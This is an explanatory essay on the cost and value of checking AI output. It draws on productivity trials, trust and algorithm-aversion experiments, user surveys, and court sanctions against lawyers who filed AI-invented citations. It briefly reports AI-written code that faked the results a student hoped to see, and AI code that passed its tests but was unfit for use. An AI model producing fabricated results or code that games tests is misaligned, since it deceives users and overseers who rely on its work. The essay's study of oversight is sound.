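Both costs are in minutes, and t is the error rate below which checking isn't worthwhile. A lawyer who catches 70% of errors in 20 minutes has a κ of about 16.6 minutes, and $50,000 is worth 15,000 minutes of their time. If repairs take almost no time, t is about 0.11% and the lawyer should check for 48 minutes. The tool then saves only 7 minutes, but only 0.11% of memos go out with errors. Compared with writing by hand at an error rate of 0.4%, the lawyer gains about $168 per memo with the 48-minute check and $17 with the 20-minute check. Most of the $168 comes from avoiding errors.

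A lawyer who bears a quarter of the loss would check for only 25 minutes, and about 0.44% of memos would go out wrong. How responsibility is divided therefore affects both whether people use the tool and how carefully they check its work.

Under the formula, if the tool improved from 98% to 99.8% right, the best checking time for a lawyer who bears the whole loss would fall from 48 minutes to 10. But 0.11% of memos would still go out wrong, because the lawyer would check less. Making errors easier to find, by contrast, would reduce the number that get through.

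Trusting the AI too much is expensive in this model. A lawyer who believed the error rate was 0.2% when it was really 2% would also check for 10 minutes, which would save $127 of time but add about $500 of expected loss.

Lijo tested some of these predictions on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked short financial briefs against company filings. The instructions stated the cost of each check and each missed error. When Lijo told the reviewer that 3% of drafts were wrong, although the true rate was 30%, a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when it was given the true rate. But the reviewer nearly always checked either everything or nothing, whereas the formula predicts a gradual change. The experiment is also weak evidence about people, who get tired and are seldom told the costs.

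In one part of Lijo's study, checking clearly wasn't worth the money. Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote 20 briefs with no errors deliberately planted in them, and the reviewer checked every line and corrected nothing. Drafting and review together cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write the briefs by itself, and took about three times as long. Lijo could tell that the review was unnecessary only by comparing the briefs with known correct figures.

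### What the comparison leaves out

The calculation treats its inputs as fixed and known, but the catch rate tends to fall as errors become rarer, and a reviewer may not know how much harm an error will cause. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) describes a summary of a police incident report that looks like a minor administrative convenience until a supervisor uses it to decide whether to escalate a concern about someone's safety. The officer who approved the summary could not have estimated L sensibly.

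An average also doesn't show whether a single loss could ruin someone. A large firm that produces many memos can absorb one $50,000 loss, but a lawyer working alone may not be able to, and might reasonably refuse a tool that saves money on average.

Errors can also spread. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models an agent whose unreviewed actions build on earlier unreviewed actions, so the expected harm from each unreviewed action rises with the share that nobody reviews. Even if reviewing any single action takes more effort than its expected harm justifies, reviewing none of them may be unwise. *Queue & AI* (2026) describes a related problem in offices, where an error that one reviewer misses becomes extra work for someone else. Studies that report only the average time saved on a task can miss this extra work.

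People also differ in how well they check. In Huang and colleagues' model, a small difference in checking ability can lead one worker to delegate and check carefully, and another to delegate and not check at all. A firm-wide average catch rate would not show these differences.

Saved time is worth $200 an hour only if the lawyer does something useful with it. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) surveyed workers and found almost no correlation (0.008) between the time they had saved with AI and the change in their output. The workers estimated both themselves, so the true relationship could be stronger.

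Some of the omissions favor AI. A tool can catch its user's mistakes, which may make it worth using even if it takes longer. In one trial that Lijo cites, physicians using AI spent about two minutes more on each case and scored 6.5% higher for their reasoning.

### What makes checking cheap or dear

Checking takes the least effort when a person can run a test. A programmer who asks an AI for a function that sorts invoices by date can try the function on a few invoices and see within seconds whether the order is right. The programmer doesn't need to understand every line to learn something useful, and can run the same test after each change.

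A director might ask an AI whether the company should open an office in Brazil. The director can check the tax rates in the answer, but the recommendation depends on how much weight to give each risk and on what competitors will do. The result may not be clear for years, and even then nobody will know what would have happened otherwise. To check the recommendation properly, the director has to think through the decision, which is most of the work the AI was supposed to save.

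Most office work falls between these, and even code is not always easy to check. Relins and Birks cite an evaluation in which AI-written code often passed its automated tests but was still unfit for use. A test checks only what its writer thought to include, so a person may still have to read the code to see whether it is secure or fits the rest of the program.

A source that the reviewer can open also makes checking faster, but a lawyer needs much longer to judge whether a case supports the argument than to confirm that it exists. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested how well AI models make that judgement, and concluded that checking only that a case exists may miss the errors that matter. Software doesn't yet remove the difficulty. In *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), an AI agent searched for errors planted in excerpts from legal briefs, and misrepresentations of what a case said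 were the hardest to detect.

The cost of checking also depends on expertise and access. A property specialist who has to approve a tax memo may need help from a colleague whose time is expensive. *Alignment Debt* (Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys, 2025) surveyed 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria. Among those who had trouble with unreliable or locally irrelevant answers, 91.5% said they verified outputs, compared with 80.8% of the others. The same check can be harder and more expensive for these users than for someone in a London office, because mobile data is expensive, connections drop, and good local sources may be missing or behind a paywall.

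*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the gap between producing work and checking it will widen. Computing makes it cheaper to automate work, while checking costs more when results take a long time to appear and few people have the expertise to judge them. The paper predicts that competition will then push firms to use unverified work. This forecast is theoretical, and better checking tools could slow or reverse the trend.

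### The argument from policing

Relins and Birks argue that, for much analytical work, an organisation cannot review an AI's output thoroughly and still gain productivity from using it. They are writing about police forces that use general-purpose AI to summarise evidence or assess a case.

With older, narrower tools, the person and the machine have different jobs. A system that estimates whether someone will reoffend produces a score, and its developers can measure how often such scores are wrong. An officer using the score adds information the system lacked and decides what to do, without having to repeat the calculation.

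A general-purpose system, by contrast, writes the analysis that the officer would otherwise have written. To check it properly, the officer must either already know the right analysis, in which case they did not need the system, or work it out, which means doing the work again. On this argument, the system saves time only to the extent that officers relax their review. Relins and Birks recommend that police forces pause operational use until there is evidence about how these systems behave in particular policing tasks.

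The argument is strong when the error is an omission. An officer can check each sentence of a summary against a witness statement, but has to read the whole statement to find out whether the summary omits an important detail. With a long file of evidence, that may take nearly as long as writing the summary.

Relins and Birks's argument is weaker as a general rule, because someone able to produce an analysis may not need to produce it in order to check it. An experienced officer may recognise in ten minutes that a chronology is sound, even if it would have taken an hour to write. The lawyer in the memo example saves time the same way, by checking for 20 minutes instead of writing for 60. Relins and Birks identify a type of work where the savings may disappear, but they don't measure how long police reviews take, so they don't establish how much police work is of that type.

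Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, makes a similar argument about law. Lawyers have a duty not to mislead the court, so the more they use AI, the more they must verify by hand, and the net value will often be negligible. Yuvaraj calls this a hypothesis in the University of Auckland's *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025). A critic in the Canadian legal magazine Slaw, in *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), objects that the argument has no new evidence behind it and that firms adopt AI only for particular parts of their work. Both objections seem fair. Timing lawyers on different tasks, including the checking, would settle the matter.

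### How much time people spend checking

Few studies have measured the effort of checking an AI's work. *The Checking Problem* (2026) notes that four of the best-known productivity trials, covering programming, professional writing, customer support and consulting, measured what people produced with AI but not how much effort it took to check.

GDPval, a collection of professional tasks that OpenAI uses to test its models, allows a rough estimate of how much time AI saves in office work when an expert checks it. Lijo reports that experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review an attempt at it. GPT-5, since superseded, produced a draft in about 4.5 minutes. OpenAI announced that leading models could do such tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts. But Lijo calculates that if an expert reviews every draft, the whole process is at most 3.6 times faster, even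 if every draft is perfect. If the expert has to redo every unsatisfactory draft from scratch, it is only about 1.1 times faster. The 109 minutes is how long experts took to grade the work, and an ordinary review might be quicker.

Software provides better evidence. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) asked 16 programmers to complete 246 tasks on large projects they knew well, and randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. The programmers mainly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but the programmers still believed afterwards that AI had made them 20% faster.

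Screen recordings showed that the programmers spent about 9% of their time on AI-allowed tasks reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, so they checked some work only to discard it. Three-quarters said they read every line of AI-written code. Checking therefore took substantial time, but the programmers also spent time writing prompts and waiting for answers. There was also a lot of variation around the average. When Lijo reanalysed the data, they were consistent with AI having helped on as few as 3% of the tasks or as many as 82%.

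Those models are now old, and later results look better for AI. METR (2026), the research organisation that ran the trial, repeated it from August 2025 with newer tools, including the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. Returning programmers took an estimated 18% less time on tasks with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, though both estimates were also compatible with a slowdown. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had left some tasks out of the study because they did not want to do them without AI. METR therefore thinks the true benefit was probably larger, but considers the data very weak evidence of its size.

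These trials timed the person who used the tool, but much of the checking in a software company falls on colleagues, who review each proposed change, called a pull request, before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. The company had set a goal of doubling completed pull requests per engineer. The developers used Cursor and then mostly Claude Code. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were released during the study, but the records don't show which model each person used.

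Output per developer roughly doubled. He and colleagues attribute about a 1.5-fold increase to individual developers' use of AI, and they cannot tell how much of the rest also came from AI. The total number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to handle. Changes the company had labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer from first human review to completion than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. That time includes waiting as well as checking.

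The company did not double reviewers' time, and the share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. A count of completed work would have shown that code was being written faster but missed the decline in human review.

The thinner review may not have done much harm. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But He and colleagues warn that these coarse measures can miss defects and service failures. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the evidence on AI-assisted programming, reports less reassuring figures from the analytics company Faros AI on a much larger group of 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026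 individual developers were still producing more with AI, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had grown several times faster than their output.

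## Why do people stop trusting a tool they cannot check?

Reviewers who lack the time to check everything have to decide how far to trust the tool, and they learn how far mostly from experience. Someone who uses a weather app finds out within hours whether a forecast of rain was right, and after a few months has a fair idea of how much to trust the app. A lawyer who signs an AI-drafted memo may hear nothing for a year. The silence could mean that the memo was sound, or that nobody has looked up its citations yet.

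Prompt feedback generally builds trust in an accurate system. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021), people who learned how each prediction turned out came to trust an accurate AI more over time. But their trust dropped right after any case where they relied on the AI and it did worse than they would have alone. Their next prediction also tended to be less accurate. These analyses were exploratory, so they don't establish that the drop in trust made the predictions less accurate.

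Late or missing feedback makes it hard to tell a good tool from a bad one. Suppose an AI system makes a serious error in one memo in ten, and the lawyer eventually hears about three in ten of those errors. The lawyer then has about a 54% chance (0.97²⁰) of hearing about no errors in twenty memos. With a system that errs in one memo in fifty, the chance is about 89% (0.994²⁰). A clean record over twenty memos is more likely than not with either system, so it is only weak evidence of which one the lawyer has.

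### Doubting every output or none

Even a lawyer who knew the tool's exact error rate would not know which memos to doubt. Suppose 2 memos in 100 contain a serious error, and 10 of the 100 are about tax. If the tool fails only on tax, a lawyer who has noticed this can check those ten memos and find both errors. If the errors are scattered at random, any ten memos the lawyer checks have an 81% chance of containing neither error. The lawyer can still choose how long to spend on each memo, but has no reason to doubt one more than another.

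An AI system could help by displaying its confidence in each answer, if that figure is informative. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) used a betting game to test what happens when the figure is uninformative. Each participant saw 60 answers from a simulated AI, judged whether each was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgement and then learned the result. The questions had fictional premises, so participants could not look up the answers and had mainly the displayed confidence to guide them.

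For one group, the AI was right about 70% of the time and usually showed higher confidence when it was right. A second group saw the same kind of answers, except that answers 11 to 15 were all wrong and shown with at least 70% confidence. After those five answers, the second group bet about 5 cents at a time, compared with 7 cents in the first group, and judged correctly 78% of the time, compared with 89%. They also earned less, 4.0 cents per question compared with 5.2. Right answers shown with low confidence reduced bets by less but cut earnings almost as much, to 4.2 cents.

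Dhuliawala and colleagues then varied the number of confidently wrong answers. One had no clear effect on people's bets, but three did. By the last twenty questions, people who had seen five had largely recovered their ability to tell whether the AI was right. They judged correctly 90% of the time, against 92% for people who had seen none, but still bet less, at 5.3 cents against 6.8.

The game took about seven minutes, so it cannot show whether trust would return over months of work. A bet reflects people's confidence in their own judgement as well as their trust in the AI. Still, a hallucination in a legal memo is much like one of those five answers, because the software presents the invented case in the same tone as the real ones.

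### Algorithm aversion

*Algorithm Aversion* by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) gave a name to the idea that people abandon a machine after seeing it make mistakes. In the first of its five studies, 361 people acted as admissions officers and predicted how well business students had done, using details from the students' applications. A statistical model made predictions from the same data. Some participants first went through 15 practice cases and saw the true results alongside their own predictions, the model's or both. Everyone then chose whether to be paid based on their own predictions or the model's.

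People's errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's on this task, and nearly twice as large on another, ranking American states by number of airline passengers. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than people who had not. This was generally true even of those who had just seen the model outperform them, although in one of the studies the difference for that group could have been due to chance. People consistently lost confidence in the model after seeing its errors, but mostly did not lose confidence in a person after seeing that person's larger errors. Dietvorst and colleagues compare this to a driver who excuses their own bad choice of route but stops trusting a GPS device that makes the same mistake.

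These participants saw the right answer after every practice case, so they knew the tool's record when they turned away from it. The studies therefore concern visible errors rather than an inability to check. Forecasts are also nearly always a little off, whereas a legal citation is either real or invented. A lawyer who assumed that a tool never invents cases, and then finds an invented one, may be right to trust it less, and avoiding the tool is a mistake only if the alternative is worse.

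The same researchers later found that people were more likely to use an imperfect model if they could change its predictions. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2020), 288 people predicted students' results on a maths test and could choose to use a model that they knew was off by 17.5 percentile points on average. Only 32% chose the model when they had to accept its predictions unchanged. When they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 points, 76% chose it, and when they could overrule 10 of its 20 predictions, 73% did. In a further study, how much adjustment the researchers allowed made little difference. People who could make adjustments also kept their confidence in the model after it erred.

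The proposed explanation is that people dislike being unable to step in when they suspect a mistake. Those who could adjust the model's predictions by up to 10 points changed them by less than 5 on average, so they kept most of its accuracy. Being able to edit the output may lead reviewers to accept a good tool they would otherwise refuse, but it might make them just as willing to accept a bad one. It also does not help a lawyer find the citation that needs editing.

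A good deal of evidence also suggests that people have no general aversion to algorithms. Some researchers have found the reverse, which they call algorithm appreciation. Even in the 2015 studies, people who had not seen the model's results were more confident in its forecasts than in human ones. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from experiments with 76,142 people and found an average effect against AI of 0.21 standard deviations, small by the usual conventions. They argue that resistance depends heavily on the context, is changing quickly and often results from how researchers study it.

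A second review, covering 163 studies, proposes that people prefer a machine when they think the AI is more capable than a person and the decision doesn't need to take account of someone's individual circumstances (MIT Sloan, *Why our minds sometimes say no*, 2025). If either condition fails, they tend to prefer a person. Patients may therefore want a human doctor to check for skin cancer even where an AI is more accurate. Both reviews are evidence against the idea that people generally dislike advice from machines, but they are compatible with the narrower finding that seeing errors reduces trust.

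That narrower finding seems to hold for generative AI too. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 American adults an AI tool's attempts to draw ten diagrams from written instructions. One, three or five of the diagrams were wrong, depending on the group. Participants then wrote their own instructions for new diagrams and bid for the chance to use the tool, with a 50-cent reward if the result was right. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five.

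The decline was gradual. If the tool had kept the same success rate, a chance to use it would have been worth about 45 cents after one error in ten and 25 cents after five in ten. By that rough measure, people undervalued the more reliable tool most, though they may have doubted their own ability to write the instructions.

Anthis and colleagues had expected errors on simple diagrams to make the tool seem less predictable, and so to put people off more than errors on complicated ones. The average bids were 23 and 25 cents, a difference that chance could explain. The researchers suggest that people may tolerate a strange pattern of failures if they can learn it. People rely on calculators without hesitation, for example, even though no human is perfect at arithmetic and useless at conversation. Both patterns in this experiment were fairly easy to spot, and no participants saw errors without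 a pattern, so the suggestion remains untested.

### What users report

In December 2025 Anthropic invited users of its Claude models to talk to an automated interviewer about their hopes and worries about AI. *What 81,000 people want from AI*, which Anthropic published in March 2026, covers interviews with 80,508 people in 159 countries. Unreliability was the most common worry, raised by 26.7%, ahead of jobs and the economy at 22.3%. This category includes hallucinations, invented citations and the effort of checking for them. One American said an assistant that sounds sure but is often wrong creates a permanent "fact-check tax".

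At some point in their interviews with Anthropic, 37% of people cited AI's unreliability as a harm to good decisions, while 22% mentioned AI as an aid to them. Of those who cited the harm, 79% had experienced it and the rest expected it. One researcher recalled answers that were "internally consistent, confident, and wrong in subtle but compounding ways". Such errors are hard to learn from because they are hard to notice.

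Nearly half of the lawyers had encountered unreliable output themselves, yet lawyers also reported the highest rate of actual benefits to their decisions. They may use AI for more decisions that matter, which would give them more chances to experience both. Or they may notice more errors because they know how to look up a case and have a professional reason to do so. If so, people in another occupation might complain less only because they miss more of the errors. The interviews do not show which explanation is right.

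Everyone in the sample was an active Claude user who chose to take part. The sample therefore excludes people who gave up on AI because of its mistakes, so the interviews cannot show how often bad experiences lead people to stop using AI. The interviewer asked about hopes before worries, which may have made the answers more positive, and Anthropic used its own model to classify the answers. But the interviews show that many people keep using AI after its errors have affected them.

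In a smaller survey, *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) questioned 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about how hallucinations affected their trust in tools such as ChatGPT. Among the 187 who used such tools, 49% said that hallucinations had not changed their trust, 20% trusted the tools slightly less and 31% much less. Some people lost trust during the survey itself, when they saw an example of a hallucination. "Now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure," one wrote. Although the example contained no information about those earlier answers, it showed this person that some of them might be wrong, and they had no way to tell which.

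A quarter of the participants decided what to check based on how much an error would matter. One trusted the answers completely when a mistake was acceptable, and 70% to 80% otherwise. This is a sensible partial solution for people who cannot tell which answers are wrong, because they can usually tell which ones are important.

### Giving up one task at a time

People who lose trust in a tool often stop using it for some tasks and keep it for others. Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026) interviewed 36 graduate students at an American university between May and September 2025 for *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*. Thirty-five mentioned hallucinations, 31 checked answers against other sources and 25 described losing trust. Twenty-two had stopped using language models for particular tasks, but only one avoided them altogether.

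One student had stopped asking the model for research papers because it kept inventing them. Judging by feel, the student said that sorting through the fakes would take "as much time or more" than finding real papers by hand.

Another student had relied heavily on ChatGPT to write code for statistics, and had forgotten basic steps such as how to set up a table of data. Then a graph did not change, whatever data the student put in. The AI-written code contained a function that generated the results the student had hoped to see. After this and another failure, the student went back to consulting programming forums and documentation first, and used the model only as a last resort, for tasks that did not have to be completely accurate.

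Viana and colleagues describe continued use as a cycle. After a failure reveals a risk, the user finds a way to manage it and a reason to accept the remaining risk, until the next failure. The most common reason, given by 33 students, was that they kept AI to suitable tasks, while 29 cited the time it saved, 17 cited their institution's demands, and 15 said everyone else was using it. The researchers conclude that continued use is a form of compliance under pressure. This may be true of some students, but more of them mentioned saved time than pressure, and the interviews cannot show what they would have done in a less competitive setting. The group was also small, and the students were recalling their experience with older tools.

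Narrowing use in this way can bring trust closer to the tool's real reliability on each task, but people can respond only to the failures they have noticed. An omission from a summary is harder to expose than an invented research paper, and 32 of the 36 students used AI for summaries. Ryser and colleagues also found people who said they always checked the output but admitted to accepting summaries uncritically. Users may therefore stop using the tool for tasks where errors are easiest to find and continue to trust it where errors are hardest to find.

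### Relying on outputs without checking them

People in large surveys seem less careful than these users. Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025) reports that researchers at the University of Melbourne, working with the accounting and consulting firm KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. According to The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge*, 46% of people were willing to trust AI systems, but 66% had relied on AI output without evaluating its accuracy, and 56% had made mistakes in their work because of AI.

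The 66% is easy to misread because it does not separate someone who skipped a check on a lunch invitation from someone who never checks anything. University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust in AI global insights 2025 Australia snapshot* (2025) describes the behaviour as "relied on AI output at work without evaluating its accuracy", and 57% of Australian respondents reported it. In Ryser and colleagues' survey, 38% of participants always checked, 51% checked some outputs and 11% checked none. The 62% who did not always check is close to the 66% in the global survey, but most of them did check some of the time. The two groups are not directly comparable, and people may exaggerate how careful they are.

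So the same person often doubts AI on one task and relies on it unchecked on another. Different people can also respond in opposite ways to the same tool. In *UXer-AI Collaboration Process for Enhancing Trust*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) held workshops where app and website designers used generative AI to help redesign Netflix's mobile app. The 27 senior designers generally distrusted the answers and complained that they had no evidence to check them against. Among the 15 junior designers, some found the answers persuasive and trusted them highly, while others worried about hallucinations but thought checking was too much trouble.

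These reactions make sense if the designers had little evidence about whether any particular answer was right. A person's reaction then depends on other things, such as how fluent the answer is, how soon the work is due, whether the tool has embarrassed them before and whether colleagues use it. People who trust the tool usually don't notice the errors they leave unchecked, and people who have given it up never see the answers it would have got right, so both have few reasons to change their minds.

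A person can also switch suddenly from trusting a tool completely to refusing to use it. A lawyer might sign two hundred memos without opening any of the cited cases, then learn from a judge that one citation was false and give up the tool. The tool's error rate may not have changed. The lawyer never had enough evidence to justify that much trust, and one bad memo in two hundred is little reason to abandon the tool unless such an error does very serious harm.

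Showing people the evidence for an answer can restore their trust. Yoon and colleagues built a prototype that compared the AI's answers with company documents, web pages and the answers of other AI tools. Twenty practitioners rated it far more trustworthy than the ordinary tools, but they all tried the ordinary tools first, and the ratings do not show whether that trust was better justified. In research that Ryser and colleagues review, people tend to trust an answer that comes with references even when the references are fabricated or irrelevant, though their trust typically falls once they check the references and find them wrong.

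Clear accountability may also help. In University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), 82% of respondents said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if it were clear who was accountable when something went wrong. But 84% said the same about monitoring the system's accuracy, and 84% about letting people override its output. Respondents seem to have welcomed nearly every reassurance on the list, so the 82% is weak evidence of how much accountability in particular would change what they do. A lawyer who knows who is accountable for a false citation still doesn't know whether the citation is false, but relying on the memo could be more reasonable if whoever is accountable can also check the citations.

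## What happens to a professional who approves a wrong AI output?

A lawyer who signs a court filing is accountable for its contents, including any false citations. Judges have enforced this duty so often that law now has the fullest record of what happens to professionals who approve a wrong AI output. Medicine has produced fewer rulings, but two experiments suggest how a jury might treat a doctor who disagreed with an AI.

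### What a lawyer's signature certifies

In American federal courts, a lawyer's duty to check a brief comes from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. By signing the brief, the lawyer certifies that, to the best of their knowledge and after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. The test is generally objective, so a lawyer who honestly believed that an invented case was real has still broken the rule if a reasonable lawyer would have checked. However, some appeals courts require bad faith when a judge raises the matter without a request from the other side.

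Lawyers can't pass this duty to anyone else. In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (2026), Vice Chancellor Will of Delaware's Court of Chancery applied a similar rule and wrote that a lawyer cannot meet it by relying on a paralegal, "much less on an artificial intelligence program".

The duty is also the same whether or not the lawyer used AI. Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #22* (2026) describes a Nebraska Supreme Court ruling of 4 December 2026 about a criminal appeal brief that cited two fictitious cases. The lawyer admitted that she had not checked enough, but denied that generative AI had written that part of the brief. The court never established where the cases came from. It removed them and the accompanying arguments, and referred the lawyer to its disciplinary counsel.

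### Mata v. Avianca

The first well-known AI case was Mata v. Avianca, a personal injury claim against an airline in a federal court in New York. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of such rulings, records that the passenger's lawyers turned to ChatGPT because their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases. Their brief cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned these decisions, the passenger's lawyers stood by them and submitted supposed copies, which ChatGPT had also written.

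On 22 June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, for which all three were jointly liable. He also made the lawyers write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. He found that they had acted in bad faith and punished them for defending the fake cases as well as for citing them.

Judge Castel attached a copy of one of those fake cases to his ruling as a warning, but this briefly made the case harder to recognise as fake. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) recounts that the two main legal research services, Westlaw and Lexis, imported the fake case's full text, with links to other fake cases. They removed the text within days.

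### How many cases there are

In April 2025, Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, started a database of rulings in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. It also includes some rulings in which nobody confirmed that AI was involved. The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* reported 129 cases in May 2025. A year later the database listed 1,455. The legal software vendor Vaquill AI (2026) found 2,184 when it checked on 12 October 2026, two days after the last update. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026), published on 23 November, gives the latest count, 2,334. A British barrister's separate list had reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October, according to *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026).

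Most of these cases involve people who represented themselves. More than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

A running total can only rise, so the number of new cases is more informative, and it has been falling. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had 117 by 23 November, on pace for about 200, though late additions could raise the figure. Charlotin mainly attributes the decline to better AI models and tools. He also doubts that the problem was ever very large: "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered."

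The database can include only errors that someone noticed and a judge wrote about. To measure the errors themselves, Benjamin Sobel, Brandon Liu and Sunoo Park looked for invalid case citations in millions of filings from 2015 to 2025. They found no spike, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Sobel, Liu & Park on Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026). Their first explanation is that humans are bad at citation too. If so, invented cases may be hard to tell from ordinary mistakes, and the lack of a spike does not prove that invented cases are rare. The 2,334 cases are better evidence of how often courts object to false citations than of how often lawyers file them.

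### Dividing blame among several signers

Several lawyers often sign the same brief, and only one of them may have used AI. The most detailed ruling on this situation is *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc.* (2026), a patent case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas. Judge Julie Robinson considered the conduct of five lawyers whose names appeared on two faulty briefs.

The main author had practised law for more than thirty years. He asked ChatGPT for supporting cases and later told it to act as a judge and write an order in his client's favor, with case law. He checked none of the results and did not tell the other four lawyers that he had used AI. Judge Robinson found that all five had broken Rule 11 because they had signed without verifying the citations. She publicly admonished all of them but set the other penalties according to each lawyer's share of the fault.

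| Signer | Conduct | Further penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Main author | Used ChatGPT twice without checking the results | $5,000 fine, removal from the case, and orders to report himself to state disciplinary authorities and file new checking procedures |
| Lead lawyer, who also managed the firm | Did not read the briefs | $3,000 fine and an order to file new checking procedures for the firm |
| Senior lawyer at the same firm | Did not read the briefs and was on holiday abroad | $3,000 fine |
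| Local counsel | Read the briefs on the day they were due but did not check the citations | $1,000 fine |
| Junior lawyer | Made minor edits, without instructions to check the law | None |

The two lawyers who read neither brief paid three times as much as local counsel, who read both and missed the errors. Their attitude also counted against them. Local counsel accepted that he should have checked and had voluntarily stopped sponsoring out-of-state lawyers for a year. The other two argued that their firm banned AI and that they had no reason to suspect a lawyer from outside the firm, but Judge Robinson replied that "they did not have to sign the documents".

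The main author had been caring for his dying mother and aunt. A person in that state may lack the self-control that Sterz and colleagues consider necessary for responsibility, and the judge took his circumstances into account. But the author could have asked the court for more time or a colleague for help, and he did neither.

It is harder to say what the junior lawyer should have done. He would have found the errors if he had looked up the cases, but his seniors had not asked him to second-guess a lawyer with thirty years' experience. Judge Robinson called his position "untenable". She still held that he had broken the rule, though his lack of power reduced his punishment.

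Other judges have varied the penalty by role. The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas cites a Wyoming case in which the drafter paid $3,000 and the other signers $1,000. In an Oklahoma case, the drafter paid $3,000, a signer who had not reviewed the filing paid $1,000, and a lawyer of record who had not signed it paid $2,000. Not signing a filing therefore does not reliably protect a lawyer of record from a penalty.

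Similar conduct can lead to different results. In November 2026 a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief with AI-generated authorities, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third was local counsel, who said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. Local counsel in a Kansas case had also received the briefs late and accepted responsibility, but he paid $1,000.

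### Penalties for hiding the error, and the cost to clients

Lawyers who conceal the source of an error tend to make their position worse, as the lawyers in Mata did. The Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 because she did not verify an AI-drafted brief and then was not forthcoming about it. A federal prosecutor blamed invented quotations on having filed a draft by mistake and did not disclose that he had used AI. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that the Justice Department's misconduct office found he had intentionally violated his duty of candor.

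Courts can also impose penalties that cost more than these fines. In a Massachusetts insurance dispute, a judge barred a lawyer from representing the plaintiffs and ordered payment of up to $10,000 in the other side's legal costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*.

Some of the blame falls on junior staff. An order from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania describes a lawyer who admitted that she had wrongly relied on others' work and who fired her firm's junior attorney. It is hard to judge whether that was fair without knowing what the junior had done. But a junior who loses a job has suffered more than most of the lawyers judges have fined.

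Clients can be harmed as well. In the Kansas case, the judge struck one brief and refused to let the lawyers replace the false authorities with real ones. The corrected version kept only three of the original case citations. The client, which had not known about the AI, had to oppose an important motion with almost no case law.

### A lawyer fined and a firm spared

Under both the Delaware and federal versions of Rule 11, which governs court filings, a law firm is jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations "absent exceptional circumstances". Vice Chancellor Will found such circumstances in the Delaware case of Leiske v. Kidd.

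The lawyer who signed the brief in that case chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. According to Brinsa, he was leading a pilot of an AI search tool and used it to help draft and condense the brief. He assigned the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal and filed the brief without verifying the cases himself. When the other side pointed out invented quotations, he filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases.

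The firm's policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output for accuracy, and more than 200 employees had completed training on AI ethics. In November 2026 Vice Chancellor Will ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 personally and did not penalise the firm. She did not order more training for him, because he had already taken several courses and led some of the firm's training.

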